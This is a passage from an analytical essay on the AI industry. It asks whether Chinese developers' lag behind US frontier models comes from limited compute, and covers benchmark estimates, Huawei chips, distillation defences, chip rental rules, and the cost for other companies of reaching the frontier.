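| R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | SpaceXAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
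| V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek gained about four points in half a year with 5% more compute, so nearly all the improvement must have come from better methods, better data or distillation. Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and the margins of error on the scores are wider than the gaps between these three models. The table also leaves out the compute for experiments, on which Anthropic far outspent both MiniMax and Z.ai.

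Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model ranked fourth on a popular index from the research firm Artificial Analysis and cost less than a tenth as much as Fable 5. By then, Z.ai had been on the US Commerce Department's list of restricted companies for more than a year, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026).

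Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes that in Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 were about images or agents, and none covered cybersecurity or very long texts. SemiAnalysis considers K3 and Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's business, which it would never have said of R1. Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi are also among the leading Chinese developers.

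### Training and serving on Huawei chips

If Chinese chips could do the same work as Nvidia's, the controls would matter much less. DeepSeek has tried to use them at least twice. In 2025, Chinese authorities urged it to train its next model on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but the team never completed a successful training run, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Huawei chips for inference. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* reported that the company had tried Huawei and other Chinese chips, found the results too poor and moved some training tasks to Nvidia chips that were allegedly smuggled.

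Analysts blamed the failed runs on Huawei's software, unstable chips and slow links between them. These problems matter more in training than in running a finished model for customers, because training keeps thousands of chips on one job for weeks and a fault in one can hold up the others. Chips that run a finished model work in much smaller groups, and an operator can restart one without losing much.

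Huawei's next chip will still be far behind Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin. At low precision, the Ascend can do 2 quadrillion operations per second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Rubin. The Ascend has half as much memory and reads from it about a fifth as fast. The gap is smaller in memory speed than in arithmetic, which is another reason to expect Huawei chips to do better at serving models than at training them, since memory speed often limits serving.

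A developer could make up for slower chips by using more of them, and China's plentiful electricity would help to power them. But separate American controls prevent SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, from buying the best production equipment, so the supply of domestic chips is limited too.

In November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that domestic chips would support all of the company's training, and MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, told staff that MiniMax would adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster. Both statements came within days of a new American rule on renting chips, so they may reflect which chips the companies can still get more than how good domestic chips have become.

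### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Estimates of the lag in 2026 ranged from six weeks to ten months. Epoch AI compares Chinese with American models on its general index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

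Others used different tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* covers work on cybersecurity by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also covers cybersecurity. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, relays the newest figure from The Information, an estimate from inside DeepSeek.

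| Estimate | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| Edwards and Emberson, general index, early 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 |
| Tveit Ihle, public tests, before GLM-5.2 | Chinese and American | 4–6 |
| Tveit Ihle, private tests, before GLM-5.2 | Chinese and American | 8–10 |
| AISI, cybersecurity, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4–7 |
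| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American | about 1.5 |
| scaling01, general index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American | 4.4–5.3 |
| Barry, cybersecurity, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed | 6–7 |
| DeepSeek, internal estimate, November 2026 | Chinese and American | 3–6 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, even unintentionally, because anyone can see its questions. Tveit Ihle found that the Chinese lag was nearly twice as large on tests with secret questions, and a US government study from May found a similar gap. I therefore trust the shorter estimates less.

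The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, where Chinese developers do especially well. Epoch AI's index instead estimates how hard each test is. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the capability needed to score 50%, and b sets how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. Take two models with capabilities of 155 and 163, and let b be 0.2. On an easy test with D = 130, they score 99.3% and 99.9%. On a hard one with D = 160, they score 27% and 65%. The models are equally far apart in both cases, but only the hard test shows it.

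GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 scored 81 and 85 on a test of command-line work, but 13 and 26 on long programming projects. Because gaps vary this much between tests, a single percentage is hard to interpret. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the US–China gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. Depending on the test, 2.7% could mean a lead of a few weeks or most of a year.

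Even on a single index, a gap can be converted to months in more than one way. Edwards and Emberson found that open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average. The frontier gains about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points would take about seven months at the usual pace. Edwards and Emberson report a shorter lag of four months because they count back to when closed models had the scores that open models have now. If the frontier has jumped since then, a follower four months behind can have more than four months of normal progress to make up.

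Chinese developers can take even longer to reach today's frontier. K3 was about five months behind by the backward-looking measure, but on scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The forecast assumes steady progress and relies on a preliminary score for K3 and an estimated score for Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI hasn't rated.

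AISI's two figures come from different kinds of test. On 70 separate hacking and security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because the test used few scenarios and a model could fail it through poor planning rather than weak security skills. AISI also said open-weight models might do slightly better with more tuning.

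Tom's Hardware presents Barry's figure of six to seven months as a general gap in intelligence, but the figure covers only cybersecurity. The evidence from before the November restrictions seems to support a general lag of about four to ten months.

### Tighter rules and better defences

In the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers faced two new obstacles at nearly the same time. American companies got better at blocking distillation, and the US government restricted the rental of chips abroad.

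In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that appeared to belong to distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI then described a campaign that began on 1 July, in which a network of more than 15,000 users tried to make its models reveal reasoning that the company normally hides. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model and credits changes in the model's design.

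Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut the data that rivals harvested from Claude by 90–99%. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure the effect on rivals' models. Later that month, The Information reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra (Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*). Moonshot has since started distilling from Google's and Meta's models too, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. A developer needs only one strong, weakly protected model to distil from, so one company's defences may mostly lead developers to use another company's models.

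Still, the defences against distillation seem to hinder Chinese developers. They told The Information that American models respond to suspicious questions with shallower answers or pass them to a weaker model. Employees said it was becoming almost impossible to obtain a frontier model's full reasoning. According to the estimate from inside DeepSeek, a complete block on distillation would increase the lag, currently three to six months, to nine months.

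Since the rental rule took effect on 19 November, an overseas data center has needed an American licence to give Chinese companies more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). At 25–35% utilization, 750 H100s would take six to eight months to match R1's training compute, and roughly nine months to a year to match Kimi K2.5's. A developer could therefore still run useful experiments below the threshold but would struggle to train a competitive large model.

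Z.ai had planned a November release for GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, according to the Reuters report *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times. A person familiar with the matter said that defences against distillation had partly caused a delay, and that the rental rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design makes GLM-5.4 perform like a model three or four times its size.

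Moonshot is more exposed to the rental rule because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It normally makes a major release every six months but expects to need 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. It has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It is now looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

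Slower releases would increase a developer's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose a developer's models are always four months behind the frontier when they come out. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows from four months to ten before the next release, and averages seven. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. The slowdown Moonshot forecasts would therefore by itself add about three months to its average lag, unless it used the extra time to build a better model.

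These are all predictions, mostly from anonymous employees, and nobody can yet measure the rule's effect. Data centers that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get licences. The delay to GLM-5.5 began before the rule took effect, so distillation defences are a more likely cause so far than lost compute.

### Have skill and copying replaced chips?

Compute alone does not easily explain the Chinese results. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months, apparently with less than a tenth of the training compute. At published rates of efficiency gain, a follower would take 7 to 25 months to close a tenfold compute gap. A lag of four to six months is shorter than even the fastest rate implies, while the lag of eight to ten months on private tests is within the range. By either estimate, the leading Chinese developers have kept up well for companies with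 so few chips.

Google has far more compute than Moonshot. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 on Epoch AI's index, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Moonshot's K3, which came out five months later. If compute alone determined model performance, Google should have been much further ahead.

However, skill alone didn't replace chips. Chinese developers rented some of the same chips as their rivals, learned from published American research and trained on the outputs of American models. Somebody still had to pay for the compute used to build those models. If OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped developing models in 2024, there is little reason to think a developer with R1's training budget would have reached Fable 5's level by now.

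DeepSeek estimates that Chinese models would be nine months behind without distillation. If this is right, distillation shortens the lag by roughly three to six months. The estimate implies that DeepSeek's staff expect their own methods and what they learn from published work to keep the company fairly close, though people usually present it as bad news for China. It reached the press through a single source and does not account for the loss of rented chips.

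### Does a lasting lag show that compute binds?

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models stayed at least four months behind through 2025. Its weak guess is that the lag stayed fairly steady because the gap in total compute did too. It expects the lag to narrow little in the next two or three years, but is much less sure about the longer run, when China may make better chips.

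Chinese laboratory leaders also blame a shortage of chips. In January 2026, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said that the gap with America might actually be widening. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, saw at most a 20% chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. He said that American companies could devote enormous amounts of compute to new research, while "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources".

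Lin's explanation describes how the chip shortage slows research. A company that must serve customers first has little computing power left for the experiments it needs to find new methods. It could follow published work successfully and still never get ahead. Tang was more optimistic by the summer. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told Elon Musk in June that Z.ai could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. The delay to GLM-5.5 makes that look less likely.

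Qian also concludes that the supply of advanced chips and memory is the binding constraint on China's computing power, after examining the country's supposed advantages in electricity, data and talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and more electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Chinese developers also have little advantage in useful data, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and China's big platforms keep their data from outsiders. As for talent, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

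This is a good argument against the idea that electricity, data or returning researchers will soon put China ahead of the United States, but a weaker one for the claim that only chips are holding Chinese developers back. Qian also says that these developers have far fewer employees than American rivals, pay about an eighth as much and still depend on outside suppliers for specialised training data. Those are shortages of talent and data, even if the lack of chips has made them worse.

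A lasting lag would also be normal for followers with plenty of chips, because a developer that learns from other companies' finished models will always come later. The French company Mistral could buy Nvidia chips freely, yet its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, slightly below the 136.5 of DeepSeek's updated V3 from two months earlier. This shows that legal access to chips isn't enough to reach the frontier, and that the export controls can't explain the whole Chinese lag. It doesn't show that chips are unimportant, because Mistral also had much less money than the American leaders.

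A widening lag would be better evidence, and there are early signs of one. In June, Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. In late November, Fable 5.2 scored 65, which was 38% higher than the 47 scored by the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, and Chinese models do less well on some of the new ones. It was also too early for the rental rule to have had much effect, so the difference mainly reflects stronger American models and possibly the defences against distillation.

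I think the Chinese record supports both readings, for different tasks. Skill and copying have made up for much of the missing compute when the aim is to match an existing capability. No Chinese developer has yet been the first to reach a new level of general capability, and the people running the laboratories say a lack of compute is a major reason.

The next year should be a better test, because the new restrictions will affect some developers more than others. Moonshot trains mainly on rented chips abroad, while Alibaba plans to rely on domestic ones. If Moonshot falls behind Alibaba while both still have similar access to American models, lost compute will be the most likely cause. If all Chinese developers slow down by about the same amount, including those with enough chips of their own, the defences against distillation will be a better explanation.

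## Which developers have reached the frontier and which plausibly could

Chinese developers show how far a company can get when it is short of chips. Several American companies have had far more chips and money than anyone else, but only some of them have built a frontier model.

The table uses version 5 of a general index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. About 60% of the index comes from tests with secret questions or answers, so developers would find it hard to prepare their models for it.

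| Developer | Best model with a score | Score | What is known of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 65 | Mostly rented; $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | Mostly rented; close to half of its $34 billion costs in 2025 went to Microsoft |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | Its own; almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined |
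| Meta | Muse Wonder | 50 or less | Its own; up to $145 billion of AI-related spending in 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | probably 50 or less | Its own; Colossus 2 alone does the work of about 1.5 million H100s |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | Rented, mostly outside China |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | Nvidia chips for training, some Huawei chips for inference |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | About $180 million on research compute in the first half of 2025 |
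| Mistral | Large 4 | 26 | Free to buy Nvidia chips, but with much less money than the leaders |

The scores for the top three developers and Moonshot date from November 2026, and those for Meta, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai date from late October. The limit of 50 comes from the October ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in that ranking and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so any Meta or SpaceXAI model in it must have scored 50 or less.

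Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are clearly at the frontier, and they have overtaken each other quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first on 28 October. Anthropic regained the lead with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November, five points above the company's previous flagship, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

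The scores partly depend on how much inference compute each model uses. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task (Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Gemini 4 Neon costs $6.44 and takes 21 minutes (Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026)). Prices aren't an exact measure of compute, but Anthropic's four-point lead over Google might shrink or disappear if both models had the same budget.

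### Meta and SpaceXAI had the chips

In the spring of 2026, the technology writer Steve Newman argued in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* that only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model takes. He said three of them, Meta, Google and xAI (later SpaceXAI), had achieved little with that spending. If he was right, money and chips are far from enough to reach the frontier.

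Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and its models that year "fell flat in Silicon Valley" (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). In June 2025 Meta invested $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI division. The investment roughly equaled Anthropic's total spending that year, although Meta also got a stake in a working business. Meta then recruited aggressively and committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure.

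The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, ten months after the Scale AI deal. Muse Wonder followed on 12 October. Wang called it a "true frontier" model, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was much larger than Spark (ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026)).

Newman had blamed Meta's earlier failures on dysfunction and turnover among its leaders and saw no obvious reason to expect better. Meta's new models are much better, so he was too pessimistic. But the improvement also supports his explanation, because Meta was already one of the biggest spenders when it released Llama 4, and its results improved after it changed its people and organisation. How much the new staff contributed is unclear, since Meta was also spending more and training larger models.

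Whether Muse Wonder is at the frontier depends on the test. It ranked first on the index's test of working with complicated PDF documents, one of nine tests, and beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office work. But its total score in October was at least eight points below the leader's. Coding and science make up half of the index, and Wang says Meta concentrated on personal assistants while its rivals concentrated on coding.

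Meta also made its claim two weeks before the new version of the index came out, which greatly changed the scores of some models near the top relative to the leader. The same Kimi K3.1 Pro model trailed the leader by three points on the old version and 12 on the new one. Muse Wonder may likewise have looked closer to the frontier on the older tests.

SpaceXAI is a better example of how much compute can help a newcomer. Elon Musk founded the company as xAI in 2023, and it built two very large data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, very quickly. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored within three points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, though it probably took several times as much compute to train. Few companies have come so close to the frontier within about two years of starting.

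SpaceXAI hasn't clearly taken the lead since. It kept the much larger Colossus 2 and continued to release competitive models, so Newman goes too far in describing it as losing important staff and having so little use for Colossus 1 that it was handing the site to Anthropic. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it fourth among developers on the older index, just behind Meta. Grok 4.7 later beat Gemini 4 Carbon on the office-work test, as Muse Wonder did.

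The experience of Meta and SpaceXAI suggests that a company with plenty of chips can get close to the frontier within a couple of years, even if its organisation is troubled. To reach the frontier itself, the two companies seem to need something that, unlike chips, can't be bought in bulk.

### Google's fall and recovery

Newman called Google the most surprising failure. The company invented the transformer, had more chips than its rivals, employed many of the best researchers and earned enormous profits from search. Yet fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey preferred its Gemini models for coding. Some of its own engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they had to stop using Claude.

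Even at the time, this judgment was more about coding tools than general capability. Months earlier, in February 2026, Google had led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, four points ahead of Anthropic (The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). By September it had fallen to seventh among developers, below Moonshot and Z.ai, but less than two months later it was first again.

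| Company | Newman's view in spring 2026 | Results in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | No leading general model, and no obvious reason to expect one | Third among developers in September; 50 or less on the new index in October |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | An unimportant player that couldn't use all its chips | Fourth among developers in September; probably 50 or less in October |
| Google | Unable to keep pace, though unwise to count out | Seventh in September, first in October, third in November |

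Google also recovered in coding. Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' coding-agent index in Google's harness, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 58 in Anthropic's. Newman's view of Google was therefore out of date within six months, at least on benchmarks.

Google can't have gained or lost enough chips to explain such large swings in its ranking. Some of the swings are due to timing, since a ranking only includes released models and a company about to release a large one will look worse than it is. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, suggested internal politics, a lack of focus and an interest in other kinds of AI as explanations. Google's internal disputes over compute may have made this worse, since a company with many chips can still leave one of its teams short of them.

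Google's chips probably helped it recover so fast. It released four models in seven weeks, and its best score rose from 50 to 61. Hardly any other developer could train, test and serve that many large models at once. A startup might run out of money after one failed model, but an organisation with plenty of compute can try again.

User votes on the website Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, give a slightly different ranking. According to the Chinese technology site IThome (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,526 points in mid-November, Muse Wonder 1,511, Opus 5.5 1,507 and Kimi K3, the highest-scoring Chinese model, 1,487. Fable 5.2 had not yet entered the overall list.

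These points work like chess ratings. If one model has d more points than another, users should prefer its answer with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Muse Wonder by 15 points and Kimi K3 by 39, which means that users would prefer it to Muse Wonder about 52% of the time and to Kimi K3 about 56% of the time. Most people's questions are easy enough for a model well short of the frontier to answer nearly as well. Meta's third place in these votes is good news for its business but weak evidence that Meta could be the first to reach a new capability.

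### Microsoft, Amazon and Apple

Microsoft and Amazon have plenty of money and own a large share of the world's AI chips, but neither has a model near the top of the index. Siegler notes that both chief executives have said publicly that they are comfortable with others leading. He also links to a July 2026 report that Amazon was phasing out most of its own Nova models.

Neither company has tried as hard as Meta or SpaceXAI to build a frontier model, so their results are weak evidence that money can't buy one. Both have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, and they rent chips to AI developers. If they used more of those chips for their own models, they would lose rental income and compete with companies they partly own. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also restricted Microsoft's own work on human-level AI until the two renegotiated it in October 2025.

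Both still have teams working on frontier models. Siegler thinks they mainly want to route each customer's request to a suitable model, using their own models where that saves money. HydraFusion, from Microsoft-owned GitHub, fits this plan. Siegler objects that a company that believed frontier models would determine the industry's future would want to own one, whatever its investments.

Apple is an even weaker test because, although it is extremely rich, it never bought AI chips on the scale of the others. In January 2026 it announced that it would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. All three companies show that money has no effect until managers spend it on training, and that some managers would rather buy models from someone else.

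### Anthropic and its landlords

Anthropic started in 2021 with no profitable parent company and no data centers, but its people were unusually experienced. Its founders had left OpenAI and included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, and Tom Brown, the first author of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The founders had learned some of what they knew from experiments on OpenAI's compute.

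According to Newman, nearly everyone in the industry agreed by late 2025 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered most, especially coding. OpenAI had more compute and has advertised that lead to investors. Newman thinks OpenAI fell behind because it spread itself across videos, wearable devices, advertising, shopping and a social network. OpenAI then improved its coding products and had roughly caught up by the following spring.

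This is some of the best evidence that the ability to develop models can decide who leads among companies with large amounts of compute. It is much weaker evidence that talent can replace compute. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than 50 times what MiniMax spent on research compute in the year ending September 2025.

The success of Claude Code left Anthropic short of chips, so it turned to its rivals for more. In late March 2026, Brown visited Musk at xAI's offices to negotiate. In May, Anthropic announced that it would lease more than 300 megawatts of computing power from SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Hindustan Times reported that the lease was part of a deal worth up to $45 billion over the coming years. SpaceX owns the site, Colossus 1, which uses chips designed by Nvidia.

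An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts including servers and cooling, so 300 megawatts could run a little over 200,000 of them. Renting that many at $3 per chip-hour would cost more than $5 billion a year. The $45 billion would pay for about eight years at that rate, so the full deal probably covers more than the first 300 megawatts.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei also asked Meta's Wang for computing capacity. Meta debated the request and decided against it for the time being. A developer that rents from its competitors takes a risk, because they can refuse when they want the chips themselves or would rather see it struggle.

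Anthropic's deal to use SpaceX's chips shows that a company can lead without owning chips, as long as it can pay for them. Anthropic had a product that customers wanted, and SpaceX could earn more by supplying chips to Anthropic than by using them for Grok. Such a market tends to move compute towards whoever can make the most money from it. Over time, the companies with the best models should end up with more compute, so compute will look like the cause of their success even where it was partly the result.

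Newman describes this as a feedback loop in which early success attracts investment, customers and staff, which lead to more success. The loop explains why OpenAI and Anthropic stayed ahead for years. Google's return to first place shows that it doesn't keep everyone else out, but Google had its own loop, funded by advertising.

Selling shares would speed up Anthropic's loop. The company hopes to raise about $100 billion, according to iXBT's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*, which cites CNBC. That would cover about three years of operations at early-2026 costs, but only about a ninth of what Anthropic has already committed to spend.

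### What entry costs now

The cost of entry depends on whether a company wants to lead or follow. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on compute for training, research and internal use. A company that hopes to compete for the lead would probably need to spend a similar amount, unless it has much better methods.

Following the frontier is far cheaper than leading it. Based on Epoch AI's compute estimate, the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $13 million on H800 chips at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. If that run took about a tenth of all research compute, as at OpenAI and Z.ai, the whole effort cost $100 million to $140 million. Chips have become more expensive since then, and Moonshot's newer models are larger, so the cost is surely higher now.

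| | To compete for first place | To follow some months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | About $12 billion a year, at Anthropic's pace | $100–140 million for Kimi K2.5, by the estimate above |
| Staff | Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, including sales and office staff | DeepSeek reportedly had 100–150 engineers when it built R1 |
| Time | Meta has taken more than 16 months since its Scale AI deal and isn't clearly there yet | About two years for xAI to get close, with a very large budget |
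| Income | Anthropic lost more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 | Far less, because the research costs less |

Reaching the frontier used to cost much less. Under the same assumptions about chips and prices, a training run the size of GPT-4's would cost about $47 million, while one the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.1 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were able to grow as the cost rose. Newman estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has increased a thousandfold since the start of 2022, and most of today's leading companies were already training large models when that expansion began.

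A newcomer also gets worse terms. Cloud providers ask startups for up to 30% of a multi-year contract in advance, and sometimes require a guarantor who will pay if the startup can't. If the 30% applies to the whole contract, a startup that needs $1 billion of compute a year for three years would have to pay $900 million upfront, before it has a model to sell.

Even a developer with a signed contract may not get any chips. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, says suppliers have announced a lot of capacity and then cancelled it or built much less. Arcee, which makes open models, had arranged both money and computing capacity with one partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data center was delayed.

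Instinct, a startup with a popular AI assistant, recently raised $1 billion, which would pay for one month of research compute at Anthropic's rate of spending. Its chief executive, Noah Shinn, has wondered whether to buy enough compute for 100 million users before the company has them. The contracts could ruin Instinct if those users never come, but if it has too few chips to serve the users who do, they will go elsewhere.

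A company that wants to stay at the frontier eventually needs enough revenue to cover its costs. If it spent $12 billion a year on research compute and 40% of its revenue on serving customers, it would need $20 billion in revenue to cover those two costs, before paying its staff. Google and Meta can use advertising profits until their AI revenue is high enough. An independent laboratory has to keep persuading investors, who could stop funding it after one bad model.

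### Who is close enough to join

Meta and SpaceXAI are the developers most likely to join the top three, because they already have most of what they need. Meta has not yet shown that its new organisation can keep improving. It has begun work on larger models, and if one of them scored within a few points of the leader on coding and science, there would be little reason to doubt it. SpaceXAI has lost important staff, so the best sign that it can catch up would be a Grok model that matches a rival model without needing several times as much training compute.

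Moonshot is next in the standings, but restrictions on chips and distillation may slow it down. Everyone else is much further back.

#### Mistral

Mistral Large 4's score of 26 is an average of four very different results. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists them as 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge and reasoning, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. If Mistral doubled the coding and science scores and kept the other two the same, the average would be about 34, just ahead of DeepSeek and Z.ai's October scores and slightly behind the 36 scored by Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model.

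Mistral lacks the money for experiments on the leaders' scale. It also still trails Chinese developers that have worse access to chips, so it seems to need better methods too, or more willingness to learn from other companies' models.

Passing DeepSeek and Z.ai would be a reasonable first goal. Progress in science would be especially convincing, because most open-weight models do very badly there. On one of the index's tests of scientific work, most of them solve fewer than 10% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% in October.

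#### New laboratories with famous founders

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. Its Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, scored 20. The model is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times so that a small network can do more computation. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that no model using as few parameters at a time scored higher.

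This efficiency is a real achievement and suggests that the laboratory has original ideas. But it is weak evidence that the laboratory can reach the frontier, because efficiency in small models may not carry over to large ones. A much larger Inkling model with the same advantage would be far stronger evidence.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to build a superhuman system without selling products first. This avoids the distractions that Newman blames for OpenAI's lost lead, and it saves the chips that customers would use. But it also leaves the company with no revenue to pay for more compute and no product for outsiders to test.

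Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models. That would cover about two months of research compute at Anthropic's current rate of spending.

These laboratories have plenty of senior research talent. They are short of compute and income, and perhaps of the engineers and managers who can keep an enormous training run going for months. None of them had a model above 50 on the index in late October. Anthropic's history shows that a group of experienced researchers can build a leading company, but Anthropic took more than four years and started when the largest training runs were much cheaper.

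A secretive laboratory could be further along than it appears. The first public sign would probably be a contract for billions of dollars' worth of compute, since a training run on that scale is hard to hide and investors would want evidence before paying for it. An independently tested model would be better evidence of the laboratory's progress than the contract.

#### National programmes

Governments can help with money, electricity and chips. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to develop national models and planned to drop the weaker ones after regular evaluations. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that the South Korean government and several large companies would get more than 260,000 of its GPUs. If each does the work of two or three H100s, together they have between a third and a half of the computing power of Colossus 2. But they belong to several owners, some of whom want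 them for factories and robots.

India's programme is much smaller. By late 2025, its government had gathered about 38,000 GPUs for researchers and startups to rent cheaply. Even if all of them were as good as an H100, together they would have less than 3% of Colossus 2's computing power. Japan subsidises computing for many developers, including Sakana AI. This is a sensible way to build a national industry, but it leaves each developer with too few chips to train a frontier model.

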